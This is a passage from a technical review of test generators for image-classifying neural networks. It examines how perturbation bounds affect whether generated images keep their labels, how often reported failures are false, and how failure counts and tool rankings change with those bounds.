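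Pavlitskaya and colleagues could use flips and scaling safely for another reason: they adapted the annotations for each altered image, so the label did not have to stay the same. The correct answer in person detection is a set of boxes around people, and a program can move and resize these boxes along with the picture.

Software libraries have also adopted DeepHunter's approach. Huawei (2019) cited it as the reference for the fuzzer in MindArmour, a library for testing the security and robustness of networks. An example in the code sets the contrast factor to 2. If that doubles each pixel value, a pixel rises from 100 to 200, nearly twice the change that DeepHunter's default limit allows when many pixels change.

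According to the documentation for MindSpore's *mindarmour.natural_robustness.transform.image*, automatically selected parameters will preserve an image's meaning. For a transformation that bends the picture into waves, the documentation recommends a wave height of at most a tenth of the picture's length. The default height is 10, which exceeds the recommended maximum for any picture shorter than 100 pixels. For a 28 × 28 digit, that maximum is 2.8.

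*Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) takes its limits from a formal specification, a file that states which inputs to consider and what the network must do with them. The specification can give every pixel its own lower and upper limit. After each change, the tool resets any pixel value outside its range to the nearest limit. The step size scales with the range, so a setting of 0.1 changes a pixel's value by up to a tenth of the distance between its limits.

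Separate limits for each pixel could solve part of the brightness problem in the digit. A specification could let the black background rise by 60 levels while keeping the white bar unchanged, which would permit the brightening but not the black patch. But somebody would have to choose and justify those limits for each image, because the tool only enforces the specification exactly as written.

### Ranges chosen for training

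People who train networks use many of the same transformations, often over wide ranges. AutoAugment is a method that searches for combinations of transformations that improve training. Zoph et al., in *Learning Data Augmentation Strategies for Object Detection*, gave such a search these ranges, shown here beside those of DeepTest:

| Transformation | Training search | DeepTest's published table | DeepTest's guided search |
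|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | −30° to 30° | 3° to 30° | −30° to 29° |
| Shear | −0.3 to 0.3 | −1.0 to −0.1 | −0.5 to 0.4 |
| Translation | −150 to 150 pixels | 10 to 100 pixels | −50 to 49 pixels |
| Contrast factor | 0.1 to 1.9 | 1.2 to 3.0 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Brightness | factor of 0.1 to 1.9 | +10 to +100 | −21 to +20 |
| Covered square | up to 60 pixels wide | none | none |

The rotation and contrast ranges in the first and last columns are almost identical. This may be because both teams picked round numbers, and it is not independent evidence that the ranges preserve labels. Equal values can also produce different images, since a contrast factor of 0 gives a uniform grey image in the training search but would give a black one in DeepTest's formula.

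Three of the four example changes, or close equivalents, fit the training ranges. A brightness factor of 1.5 raises the road from 120 to 180, though it also clips the sky at 255. A 25° rotation and a 5 × 5 covered square are also allowed, although the training software makes the square grey instead of black. The search's final policy never rotates an image twice, but it includes rotation at magnitude 10, the highest in the policy, with a probability of 0.6.

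Wide ranges can be useful in training even if they sometimes change an image so much that its label is wrong. A network learns from many images, so a few bad examples may do little harm, and the developer can measure whether the policy improves accuracy on unaltered pictures. But a test generator reports individual images, so each wrong label can lead it to report a false failure. An improvement in training therefore doesn't show that every image within the range is a fair test.

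The two uses overlap in a method by Gao and colleagues. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method searches through variations of each training image and adds those on which the network performs worst. The bounds therefore matter more than in ordinary augmentation. If the range includes an upside-down 6, a network that correctly reads it as a 9 will seem to perform very badly, so the search will be more likely to add that image to the training data, which teaches the network to call it a 6.

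## How many generated images keep their label

Several groups have directly checked whether the images these tools generate still match their labels, some by asking people what the images show and others by using a program to compare the images with the training data. Their figures seem to conflict, partly because the groups measured different things.

Riccio and Tonella measured recognisability, label preservation and resemblance to the training data on the same images. Four of their results show how far the answers can differ:

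| Generated images | Resemble the training data, according to a program | Recognisable to people | Recognisable images that kept the seed's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, ImageNet | 100% | 60% | 83% |

DLFuzz's house numbers scored almost perfectly on two of the measures, but half of the recognisable ones no longer showed the seed's digit. The program rejected about two thirds of DeepXplore's handwritten digits, but people recognised most of them and nearly always gave them the original label. DeepJanus traces a digit's outline and bends it. Its house numbers were black and white, unlike the colour photographs in the training set, but people could still see a digit in most of them.

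### What people saw

For each tool, Riccio and Tonella collected 100 handwritten digits, 100 house numbers and 20 ImageNet pictures that the network had misclassified. The tools had started from images of a 5 or, for ImageNet, a pizza. Riccio and Tonella paid 220 people to label the images, with two people labelling each one. For each digit, people could choose any of the ten classes or answer that it was not a digit. The researchers excluded images when the two people disagreed about whether the image had a valid label, and ignored answers from anyone who got an obvious question wrong.

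They also changed DeepXplore to look for errors in a single network instead of disagreements between several. This made it depend on the seed's label, as DLFuzz does. The table below converts their percentages for the two tools into numbers of images.

| | Images left after exclusions | Recognisable | Recognisable, with the seed's label | Share of remaining images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 93 | 75 | 69 | 74% |
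| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 99 | 99 | 98 | 99% |
| DeepXplore, house numbers | 68 | 52 | 41 | 60% |
| DLFuzz, house numbers | 73 | 70 | 35 | 48% |
| DeepXplore, ImageNet | 20 | 18 | 17 | 85% |
| DLFuzz, ImageNet | 20 | 20 | 19 | 95% |

About a quarter of DeepXplore's handwritten digits were therefore false failures in this version of the tool. In the original version, which compares networks, the six digits that had turned into other digits could still be fair tests, but the 18 unrecognisable ones could not. Riccio and Tonella found that the lighting constraint had made some seeds almost completely white or black, which can happen because the total change has no limit.

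DLFuzz's result on house numbers is harder to explain. Its changes are meant to be too small to see, so they should not turn half of the 5s into something else. DeepXplore usually makes larger changes, yet more of its house numbers kept their label.

The seeds may be part of the explanation. House-number pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits, so people might not have read every original as a 5 either. The surveys did not include unaltered seeds, so they can't separate the effect of DLFuzz's changes from the difficulty of the original pictures. Tramèr's team included unaltered digits for this purpose when they tested altered handwritten ones. DLFuzz can also report several images from one seed, so the 35 house numbers that lost their label may come from far fewer than 35 original pictures.

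### How a learned validator judges an image

Having people check every image is slow, so some researchers use a learned validator, a program that estimates whether an image resembles the training data. In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) built one from a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from that list. An autoencoder trained on handwritten digits rebuilds similar digits well but unfamiliar images badly. The validator rejects an image if the autoencoder gives it too low a probability of being rebuilt.

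To choose the cut-off, Dola and colleagues gave the validator ordinary digits and pictures of clothing, then picked the value that best separated them. At that value, the validator wrongly rejected 0.3% of the digits and accepted 1.4% of the clothing. For house numbers, they used small photographs of animals and vehicles instead of clothing, and the error rates were 2.4% and 6.2%.

They then generated tests with DeepXplore and DLFuzz from 500 seeds per dataset. On four handwritten-digit networks, the validator rejected these shares of the images:

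| Change | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| DeepXplore, rectangle | over 90% on all four networks |
| DeepXplore, dark patches | under 1% on all four |
| DeepXplore, lighting | 94% and 63% on two networks, under 1% on the other two |
| DLFuzz | 36% to 46% on three networks, under 1% on the fourth |

For house numbers, it rejected 9% to 20% of DLFuzz's images. It rejected every image from a third tool, DeepConcolic, on both datasets. Dola and colleagues report an overall average of 42%.

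The rejected images are called invalid, but people were not asked to label them. The result for dark patches shows why human labels matter. A dark patch that erases part of a stroke may turn one digit into another, even though the image still looks much like the training data. A bright rectangle in an empty corner is far more unusual but may leave the digit readable.

Dola and colleagues repeated the audit with PixelCNN++, a model that estimates an image's probability directly. It separated digits from clothing about as well as the autoencoder did, but it rejected all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits, including those from the network on which the autoencoder had rejected under 1%. It also rejected more than 60% of DLFuzz's house-number images. Separating digits from clothing is evidently too easy a test to show whether a validator will reject a digit with faint noise around it.

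### Why people and validators disagree

Every handwritten digit in the MNIST training set has a black background. If a tool brightens that background slightly, a person ignores the change, but the autoencoder was not trained on grey backgrounds and reconstructs them badly. Riccio and Tonella say this is why validators rejected so many of the DeepXplore images that people accepted.

They tested the validator by Dola and colleagues, under the name DAIV, and another called SelfOracle. SelfOracle also uses an autoencoder but sets its cut-off from the training images alone, at a level that should reject only 0.01% of them. Both did remarkably badly on DeepXplore's digits:

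| | People recognised the digit (75 images) | People did not (18 images) |
|---|---|---|
| DAIV accepted | 10 | 18 |
| SelfOracle accepted | 15 | 18 |

Both validators rejected most of the good images and accepted every bad one. Filtering with either one would have left more unrecognisable digits than recognisable ones. The bad images probably included the nearly blank ones from the lighting constraint. An autoencoder trained on mostly black pictures can easily rebuild an almost black one, which would explain why the validators accepted such images.

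On ImageNet, the validators failed differently, accepting all 80 generated images, including six that two people agreed were unrecognisable. Four of the six came from Sinvad, which had combined realistic textures into images with no identifiable subject. Riccio and Tonella argue that an autoencoder trained on so many varied photographs learns edges and textures that let it rebuild nearly any image.

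Averaged across tools and datasets, the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, but agreement was only 11% and 16% on DeepXplore's digits. These figures cover only whether images were recognisable, not their labels. The study's tables conflict on SelfOracle's acceptance rate for DLFuzz's handwritten digits. One gives it as 85%, while another shows that SelfOracle accepted all 99 digits that people had agreed on.

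One response is to train validators on human judgements. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) does this with active learning, in which a program chooses which images people label. Two people outside the research team labelled its industrial images.

### Errors outside the training distribution

Related studies examine how many reported failures lie outside the training distribution, meaning they are unlike the data the network was trained to handle. The largest, *Cats are not fish* (Berend, Xie and colleagues, 2020), ran 451 experimental configurations on 42 networks with 1.2 million test images. It found that retraining worked up to 21.5% better when it took the distribution of the tests into account. This is evidence that distinguishing tests inside the distribution from those outside it is useful for improving networks, but it doesn't measure how many images kept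 their label.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) applied eight common transformations, including affine and colour changes, and counted errors with and without a check for unfamiliar images.

| Dataset and coverage measure guiding the search | Errors without the check | Errors with the check | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, neuron coverage | 24,646 | 10,983 | 55% |
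| Small photographs, finer-grained coverage | 3,656 | 3,299 | 10% |
| Handwritten digits, neuron coverage | 12,332 | 10,757 | 13% |
| Handwritten digits, finer-grained coverage | 2,395 | 2,210 | 8% |

The last column is not a rate of false failures, because an image can fail the check without causing an error. In the neuron-coverage search, the check removed 79% of the handwritten digits that the network had read correctly, compared with 13% of the errors. The cut-off was the 99th percentile of scores on the training distribution, so about 1% of ordinary images would fail too. The reductions are only approximate. In one of the four searches, the number of correctly handled images rose slightly with the check switched on, and a filter alone can't add images, so the runs with and without the check must have differed in other ways.

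The method behind the check, Outlier Exposure, has also drawn criticism. It trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated images, then treats low confidence as a sign that a new image is unfamiliar. But a classifier can also have low confidence on an ordinary image that falls between two classes, and test generators deliberately produce such images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods based on uncertainty confuse these two cases. Methods based on a network's internal features have a similar flaw, since a network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may detect cat-like or dog-like features in an aeroplane. According to the paper, Outlier Exposure does not fix the problem.

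### Comparison with the developers' own checks

Guo and colleagues found no changed labels among 366 DLFuzz images, whereas Riccio and Tonella found that half of the recognisable house numbers had changed labels. Most of the gap comes from the different image sets. Guo's team tested handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, but not house numbers. For those two kinds of image, the independent assessors found only one changed label among 99 digits and one among 20 photographs.

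The judges also had different tasks. The developers looked for images that had changed identity, while the paid assessors had to choose a label for each image. An image generated from a 5 that could also be a 6 might pass the developers' check but get a 6 from both assessors.

The other developers' figures are harder to compare because they measure different things. DeepTest's team counted 2.1% of reported errors as false alarms, judging by whether the network's steering was safe. DeepHunter's figure of up to 98% is for images that kept their seed's meaning, and Dola's 42% is for images that a program classified as unfamiliar. Neither Dola's team nor Riccio and Tonella tested images from DeepTest, TensorFuzz or DeepHunter, so those tools lack a comparable check by outsiders.

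### What a clean check can establish

A clean check puts an upper limit on how often a tool changes labels. Suppose it changes the label of a proportion *p* of its images. The chance that *n* independent images all keep their labels is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

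For 366 images, 3/*n* is 0.8%. If the true rate were higher, a sample of this size would contain at least one changed label more than 95% of the time.

However, DLFuzz's 366 images are not independent. They came from 20 seeds for each of six networks, so there were at most 120 different seeds, with an average of about three images each. Images from the same seed tend to keep or lose their label together. Altered copies of a bold, clear 7 will probably all still look like a 7, so a third copy adds little information beyond the first two. If the seed is a 4 whose top is nearly closed, several copies may look like a 9.

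Statisticians often allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here *m* is the average number of images per seed, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes are within a seed, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Nobody has measured ρ for these images, but the formula gives a range:

| ρ | Effective number of images | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
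| 0 | 366 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 181 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 120 | 2.5% |

The limit is also an average over digits and photographs, which may not keep their labels equally often. Two of the digit networks produced 101 images from 40 seeds. For these images alone, the upper limit is between 3% and about 7%, depending on ρ. The independent audit found one changed label among 99 digits, which is consistent with either figure.

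None of these limits allows for mistakes by the people checking, or applies to other kinds of image. House numbers are an obvious example.

### Generators based on diffusion models

Newer test generators often use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into a picture step by step. They can change the background, lighting or style of a scene while keeping it convincing, but they can also redraw the labeled object.

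*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used diffusion model, and two older kinds of generative model. It started with 100 pictures per task and altered the compressed representation behind each one until the classifier made a mistake or 250 rounds passed. Two people then labelled each misclassified picture. The table shows how many of Stable Diffusion's pictures were recognisable to both people and still showed the intended class, for a small starting step and one ten times larger.

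| Task | Small step | Large step |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 6 of 44 (14%) | 12 of 87 (14%) |
| House numbers | 15 of 66 (23%) | 4 of 95 (4%) |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 29 of 78 (37%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 39 of 86 (45%) | 46 of 87 (53%) |
| ImageNet, pizza | 65 of 71 (92%) | 63 of 73 (86%) |

These percentages are stricter than those in Riccio and Tonella's audit because the total includes images whose validity the two people disagreed on. Even so, most of the failures on digits and house numbers were false. The diffusion model did much better on photographs, which are closer to its original training data. With the large step, it produced 37 label-preserving failures on CIFAR-10, compared with 5 for a generative adversarial network. That is about seven times as many, although the ratio stated in the paper's text is 32.

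*DILLEMA* (2025), a tool that combines a diffusion model with a language model, preserves labels much more often. People checked 300 of its altered ImageNet pictures and found only one that had lost its label.

The results differ partly because DILLEMA's sample came from all the images it generated, while the other audit looked only at failures. As with DeepHunter's 98%, images whose labels changed can be a small share of the whole sample but a large share of the failures. DILLEMA also starts from an existing image, whereas the other experiment created its starting images with Stable Diffusion and then searched for changes that would fool the classifier.

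For driving scenes, *DILLEMA* asked separate questions about the road, vehicles and pedestrians. Excluding answers without a consensus, the road remained in 98.9% of cases, vehicles in all 24, and pedestrians in 11 of 13. Thirteen cases are too few to give a reliable rate for pedestrians, but losing a pedestrian from the image may change how the car should respond.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, a tool that needs no seed image. It makes a picture from random noise, then keeps adjusting an auxiliary network that steers the diffusion model until the system under test fails. The expected label therefore comes from what the diffusion model was supposed to draw. People rated HyNeA's pictures as up to 90% more realistic than those of earlier generators, but this rating does not measure whether the pictures match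 their expected labels.

### Which results say something about the bounds

Only an experiment that varies the bound and holds everything else fixed can show whether the bound is too wide. Most of these audits ran each tool with one set of bounds, so they describe only the images the tool produced under those bounds.

*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026) comes closest to measuring how a bound affects whether images keep their label. It varies a setting, ψ, that limits how far a generative model's compressed representations can be from typical ones. A value of 1 means no restriction, and lower values are stricter. Two people judged whether each image was a valid example of its source class, without knowing which setting had produced it. For handwritten digits, the share they accepted rose from 44% with no restriction to a peak of 80% at ψ = 0.6.

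The direction of this result is convincing, but the sample is small. The 44% is 11 images out of 25, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The best setting also depended on the images. Acceptance peaked at 0.5 for pictures of clothing, but for small photographs it peaked at 0.6 and fell slightly at the tighter setting of 0.5.

The experiment with Stable Diffusion varied the starting step and kept the bound the same. The bound was a fixed range for each number in the compressed representation, taken from values seen earlier. The search doubled its step whenever it stopped making progress, and continued until the classifier failed or time ran out. A search with a small starting step could therefore travel as far as one with a large starting step, so it is not surprising that the larger step had no consistent effect on whether images kept their labels.

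Riccio and Tonella offer some indirect evidence that keeping a generative model's internal values within the range seen in training helps its images stay recognisable. The tools Sinvad and Feature Perturbations used the same generative model on ImageNet, but only Feature Perturbations kept to that range. People found all of its images recognisable, compared with 60% of Sinvad's. The tools also alter different parts of the model, so the range may not be the only reason for the difference.

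For the older tools, the most informative result is Dola's for DeepXplore's lighting constraint. The validator rejected 94% of the images for one network and under 1% for another, even though the rule and step size were the same. The likely reason is again that nothing limits the total change. Riccio and Tonella suggest stopping once the distance from the seed passes a threshold, but they did not rerun DeepXplore with different thresholds, so their audit doesn't show which value to use.

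## How reported failure counts change with the bounds

The number of failures that a tool reports under a bound *b* is a sum:

$$R(b) = T(b) + F(b)$$

The reported failure count, *R*, is the sum of true failures, *T*, and false failures, *F*. A wider bound allows every image that a narrower one allows, plus some more extreme ones. If the tool tests all of them, neither *T* nor *F* can fall, so *R* can only stay the same or rise. A higher *R* does not show whether *T*, *F* or both have grown.

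Suppose a tool rotates each of 1,000 digit images twice, once by up to 15° and once by 15° to 30°. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Rotation | Images | Reported failures | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 15° | 1,000 | 40 | 38 | 2 | 95% |
| 15° to 30° | 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 63% |
| Whole range up to 30° | 2,000 | 120 | 88 | 32 | 73% |

Doubling the range triples the number of reported failures, but the share that are true falls from 95% to 73%. An engineer who can check every image may still prefer the wider range, because it adds 50 true failures. Someone who compares only the totals would count the wider range's 32 false failures as network errors.

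The result also depends on how many images the tool makes. If it always makes 1,000 images and spreads them evenly across the range, about 500 fall in each half of the wider range. It then reports about 60 failures, of which 44 are true. The reported count rises by half, but the engineer gains only six true failures and has 14 more false ones to sort out.

### DeepTest's counts at different thresholds

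Tian and colleagues published failure counts for ten values of λ, which sets how large a steering error counts as a failure, and five values of ε, which sets how far a setting's average error may rise before the filter discards it. These are some of their figures for all three networks together:

| λ | Simple transformations, ε = 0.01 | Simple, ε = 0.03 | Simple, ε = 0.05 | Fog | Rain | Guided search |
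|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,666 | 23,391 | 29,649 | 9,018 | 6,133 | 1,148 |
| 3 | 1,396 | 2,414 | 3,376 | 5,452 | 1,483 | 930 |
| 4 | 501 | 965 | 4,884 | 4,884 | 997 | 872 |
| 5 | 95 | 330 | 641 | 4,448 | 741 | 820 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 23 | 2,801 | 63 | 597 |

At ε = 0.01, the failure count for simple transformations falls from 15,666 to 95 as λ goes from 1 to 5, and reaches 0 at λ = 9. At λ = 5, the count rises from 95 to 641 as ε goes from 0.01 to 0.05.

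The figure of 4,884 for simple transformations at λ = 4 must be a misprint. It repeats the fog figure in the same row. Raising λ can only remove failures from the list, so the count cannot be higher than the 3,376 at λ = 3. The count at ε = 0.04 is 1,064, and a looser filter cannot lower it, so the correct figure lies between 1,064 and 3,376.

The choice of λ also changes which kind of test seems most productive. At λ = 1, rain produces five times as many failures as the guided search, but at λ = 5 the guided search produces more. With ε at 0.03, simple transformations account for 59% of all failures at λ = 1, 5% at λ = 5 and 0.1% at λ = 10. The total number of failures falls from 39,690 to 6,339 and then to 3,464.

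The published total of 6,339 hardly depends on ε, because the filter does not apply to 6,009 of those failures. Over the whole range of ε, the total at λ = 5 varies only between 6,104 and 6,650. Without Rambo's 4,112 failures in fog, the published total would be 2,227.

At λ = 1, the limit on the squared error equals the network's average squared error on unaltered images. The network's error must therefore exceed the limit on some unaltered images too, so some of the 15,666 reported failures may not be caused by the transformation. The manual check that found 27 false alarms among 330 reported failures covered only λ = 5 and ε = 0.03, so the share of true failures at other settings is unknown.

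Both thresholds limit which failures DeepTest counts, while the transformations stay the same throughout the table. Rotations go up to 30° in every row, so the table cannot show how many failures would remain if rotations stopped at 15°.

### DeepHunter's zero

Xie and colleagues kept the bounds fixed and changed the coverage measure that guided the search. They ran DeepHunter for 24 hours on each combination of network and measure. The table compares neuron coverage with a finer measure, which divides each neuron's usual output range into sections and counts how many the tests reach.

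| Network | Failures, neuron coverage | Failures, finer-grained coverage |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 (digits) | 6,900 | 1,100 |
| LeNet-4 (digits) | 4,700 | 600 |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | 2,900 | 700 |
| ResNet-20 (small photographs) | 0 | 7,000 |
| VGG-16 (small photographs) | 2,200 | 6,300 |
| MobileNet (ImageNet) | 1,500 | 10,800 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 1,300 | 8,100 |

The zero comes from the ResNet-20 search that ran out of new coverage after 24 batches of images and could then apply only single, conservative transformations. The paper gives these counts in thousands to one decimal place, so the zero could represent as many as 49 failures, which is still far fewer than 7,000.

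A limit on accumulated change affects only searches that get near it. The written bounds were the same in both columns, but with the finer-grained measure DeepHunter kept more images and could alter them again, so its changes could add up.

Another team's results suggest that DeepHunter's single transformations were mild. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) reports that a different ResNet's accuracy on the same kind of small photographs fell from 92.6% to 75.4% when each photograph was rotated once by a random angle of up to 30°. If DeepHunter had allowed rotations that wide, single transformations would probably have produced many failures on ResNet-20.

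### Widening the range itself

Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker (2022), in *Testing Deep Learning Models*, did change the ranges. They trained a digit classifier on ordinary MNIST images and tested it on transformed ones at several strengths. They then trained it on transformed images as well and repeated the test. This table shows their accuracy figures converted to errors per 10,000 images. The unaltered images produced 74 errors.

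| Transformation | Strength | Errors, ordinary training | Errors, trained on transformed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 30° | 377 | 80 |
| | 60° | 2,501 | 120 |
| | 90° | 4,296 | 155 |
| Shift, as a fraction of the frame | 0.1 | 698 | 84 |
| | 0.2 | 4,389 | 136 |
| | 0.25 | 5,933 | 176 |
| | 0.5 | 8,300 | 1,318 |
| Shear | 25 | 190 | 87 |
| | 45 | 837 | 108 |
| | 65 | 2,305 | 134 |
| | 85 | 3,752 | 273 |

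Doubling the rotation setting from 30° to 60° multiplies the number of errors by 6.6, and doubling the shift from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies it by 6.3. Two testers who both say they "rotated the digits" could therefore report very different error counts for the same network.

The last column gives a rough idea of how many errors might be false. At 90°, the classifier trained on rotated digits mislabeled only 155 images in 10,000. Nearly all the rotated images must still have contained enough information to identify the digit, so most of the 4,296 errors were probably real failures of the network. At a shift of half the frame, even the specially trained classifier made 1,318 errors, perhaps because parts of many digits were cut off.

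This comparison is weaker evidence than asking people. A network can learn that a horizontal dash is a 1 rotated by 90 degrees, while a person shown only the dash might not call it a digit. The comparison can show that the transformed image still contains the information needed to identify the digit, but not that a person would give the image its original label.

Benchmarks of corrupted photographs, such as ImageNet-C, apply each kind of noise, blur or weather effect at five levels of severity. Plotting accuracy at each level gives a similar curve, but averaging over all five levels loses it. Because the images are fixed, these benchmarks show how a network responds to stronger changes but not how a search would behave under a wider bound.

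### The same range with a harder search

A tool can also report more failures by testing more combinations within the same bounds. Engstrom's team allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels for a handwritten digit. They tested each image with one random combination, then with the worst of ten random combinations, and then with the worst of 775 combinations on a grid. An image counted as an error if the network misclassified the chosen version.

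| Images | Unaltered | One random try | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.7% | 5.8% | 26.7% | 74.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 7.4% | 39.1% | 79.9% | 97.2% |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 36.6% | 52.2% | 68.6% |

For digits, the error rate rises almost thirteenfold from the second column to the last. Most of these errors are probably true failures, because a classifier trained on the worst of ten random transformations, drawn from a slightly wider range, correctly identified 97.9% of the digits in all 775 versions. For photographs, the best classifiers trained this way reached only 71% on CIFAR-10 and 53% on ImageNet, so these results don't show whether the remaining errors are true failures. But most people would still recognise an aeroplane tilted by 30°.

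The same experiment shows how much a rule like DeepHunter's limit of one affine transformation could matter. A full search found errors on 29.0% of the digits with rotation alone and on 10.2% with shifts alone. A tool that may rotate or shift a digit, but not both, could therefore find errors on at most 39.2%, and only if no digit were in both groups. Allowing both transformations raised the figure to 74.0%, with the same bounds on each.

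Engstrom and colleagues plotted the angles at which each network made errors and found scattered groups with gaps between them. A network may fail at 12° and succeed at 20°, so testing only at the limit would miss some failures at smaller angles. DeepTest's steps of 3° could also miss failures at angles between the steps.

In some tools, changing the bound also changes the search. Zhang and Sui make each step a fixed fraction of the allowed range. If a tester doubles the range, every step also doubles, so a rise in the failure count could come from either change. To separate the two effects, the tester would have to keep the step size constant in one of the runs.

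### Recent comparisons

In *FuzzInsight*, the newest large comparison, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran 84 configurations of a fuzzer based on DeepHunter, combining seven coverage measures, three ways of picking the next image and four datasets. They did not vary how far the transformations could go, so the study does not show how failure counts change with those bounds. They dropped DeepHunter's pixel limits because such limits can exclude realistic changes in lighting and weather, and they counted every misclassified image as a failure.

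The objection to pixel limits is reasonable, but without some other limit, the failure count includes any image whose original label no longer fits. Retraining gives some indirect evidence of how many images still fit their labels. After training on some of the failures, the networks gained an average of 77.5 percentage points in accuracy on other, unseen generated images. If the original networks had misclassified all of those images, the retrained ones gave about three quarters of them the seed image's label. Some of the rest may have been false failures, and others may have been hard to classify.

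Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four tools at their default settings and left other settings to future work. Yuan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, TensorFuzz and DeepTest using one setting for each. No published experiment appears to have varied the bounds of all five early tools.

Yuan's team also replaced DeepTest's filter with one that kept an image only if its mean squared difference from the seed was below 1,000, on pixel values from 0 to 255. That limit allows a uniform brightness shift of up to about 31 grey levels, so on most pictures it would reject seven of the ten brightness settings in DeepTest's published table. The result is therefore weak evidence of how DeepTest performs under its own rules.

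### Rankings by failure count

One of Yuan's experiments shows how much even the loosest possible bound can change a comparison. They ran four existing tools and their own, DeepWalk, on a ResNet for CIFAR-10 photographs. They then removed every image that contained a pixel value outside the valid range of 0 to 255. These are the failures when a measure of how widely the network's outputs spread guided the search:

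| Tool | All failures | Failures with valid pixel values | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWalk | 21,675 | 21,675 | 0% |
| DeepSmartFuzzer | 19,196 | 10,196 | 47% |
| DeepHunter | 18,371 | 7,446 | 59% |
| TensorFuzz | 2,726 | 1,879 | 31% |
| DeepTest | 2,172 | 1,007 | 54% |

The order stays the same, but DeepWalk's lead over DeepSmartFuzzer grows from 13% to 113%. The second column may undercount the failures found by the older tools. Yuan's team removed the invalid images, although they point out that a program can easily reset the out-of-range pixel values to 0 or 255. The network might still have given wrong outputs for many of the corrected images, which would have been legitimate failures.

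In Mzoughi's results, the ranking of the tools also depends on whether the failure rate is a share of seeds or of generated images. On CIFAR-10, DeepHunter found at least one failure for 72% of its seeds, compared with 52% for Sinvad. But only 6% of DeepHunter's generated images were failures, compared with 80% of Sinvad's. DeepHunter makes many mild alterations to each seed, and most of them don't cause failures.

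Another tool in that comparison, DeepFault, alters pixels to activate neurons it has linked to past errors. It found failures for 1% of the handwritten digits, the lowest rate of the four tools, and for 90% of the small photographs, the highest. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its method is poorly suited to simple digits. The size of the changes is at least as good an explanation, because by their measure DeepFault altered the photographs about 60 times as much as the digits. Running it on digits with larger changes would help decide between these explanations.

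Sinvad scored highest in the comparison, causing a misclassification for every ImageNet seed, but its output included black images. A tool that produces unrecognisable pictures can reach 100% on any network, so ranking tools by failure count rewards the fault that a bound should prevent.

Rankings of coverage measures have the same weakness. Over all seven networks, DeepHunter reported 19,500 failures with neuron coverage and between 34,600 and 54,200 with each of the other five measures. Neuron coverage may be a poor guide, or DeepHunter may keep so few images when it uses neuron coverage that changes seldom add up. If the second explanation is right, wider single steps would help neuron coverage more than the other measures. Xie's team could have tested this by repeating the ResNet-20 run with larger rotations and brightness changes.

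### What to publish with a count

A failure count should be reported with its bounds, in enough detail for someone else to apply them. Those details include the scale of the pixel values, the image from which the tool measures change, and the rule for repeated transformations. TensorFuzz's limit of 0.4, for example, is given without a scale, and that omission alone means the possible interpretations differ by a factor of two.

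Testers should also report failure counts at several bounds, with the number of images generated at each. They should say how many seeds the failures came from, because a few seeds can produce many failures. When Vekariya and colleagues picked images with TensorFuzz's method, only 7% of the available seeds led to a failure, compared with 65% with DeepHunter's method and 78% with a new one that spreads the alterations more evenly.

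Finally, people need to check a sample of the reported failures at each bound. In the invented example, a tester could check all 40 failures from the narrow range and a random 40 of the 80 from the outer range. If 25 of the 40 sampled from the outer range are true failures, the estimate for that range is 80 × 25/40 = 50. A single sample from the combined list would put the share of true failures near 73% and would not show the drop to 63% in the outer range, which a tester needs to know when choosing where to set the bound.

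Some researchers rule out false failures by redefining failure. *Testing Neural Networks via Bayesian-Guided Exploration of Decision Landscapes* (2026) still uses the number of failures as a measure, but defines a failure as any change in the network's prediction, whether or not the new prediction is wrong. The count still rises with the bound, and it no longer measures how often the network is wrong.

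A tool can also search for the whole curve from the start. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search with two goals: to disturb a robot's control output as much as possible and to change as few pixels as possible. The search keeps each alteration that no other alteration beats on both goals. If one alteration changes 50 pixels and shifts the output by 5°, and another changes 200 pixels and shifts it by 12°, the search keeps both. A reader can then pick a limit on the number of pixels and see the largest disturbance the search found within it.

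## Setting bounds from human recognition

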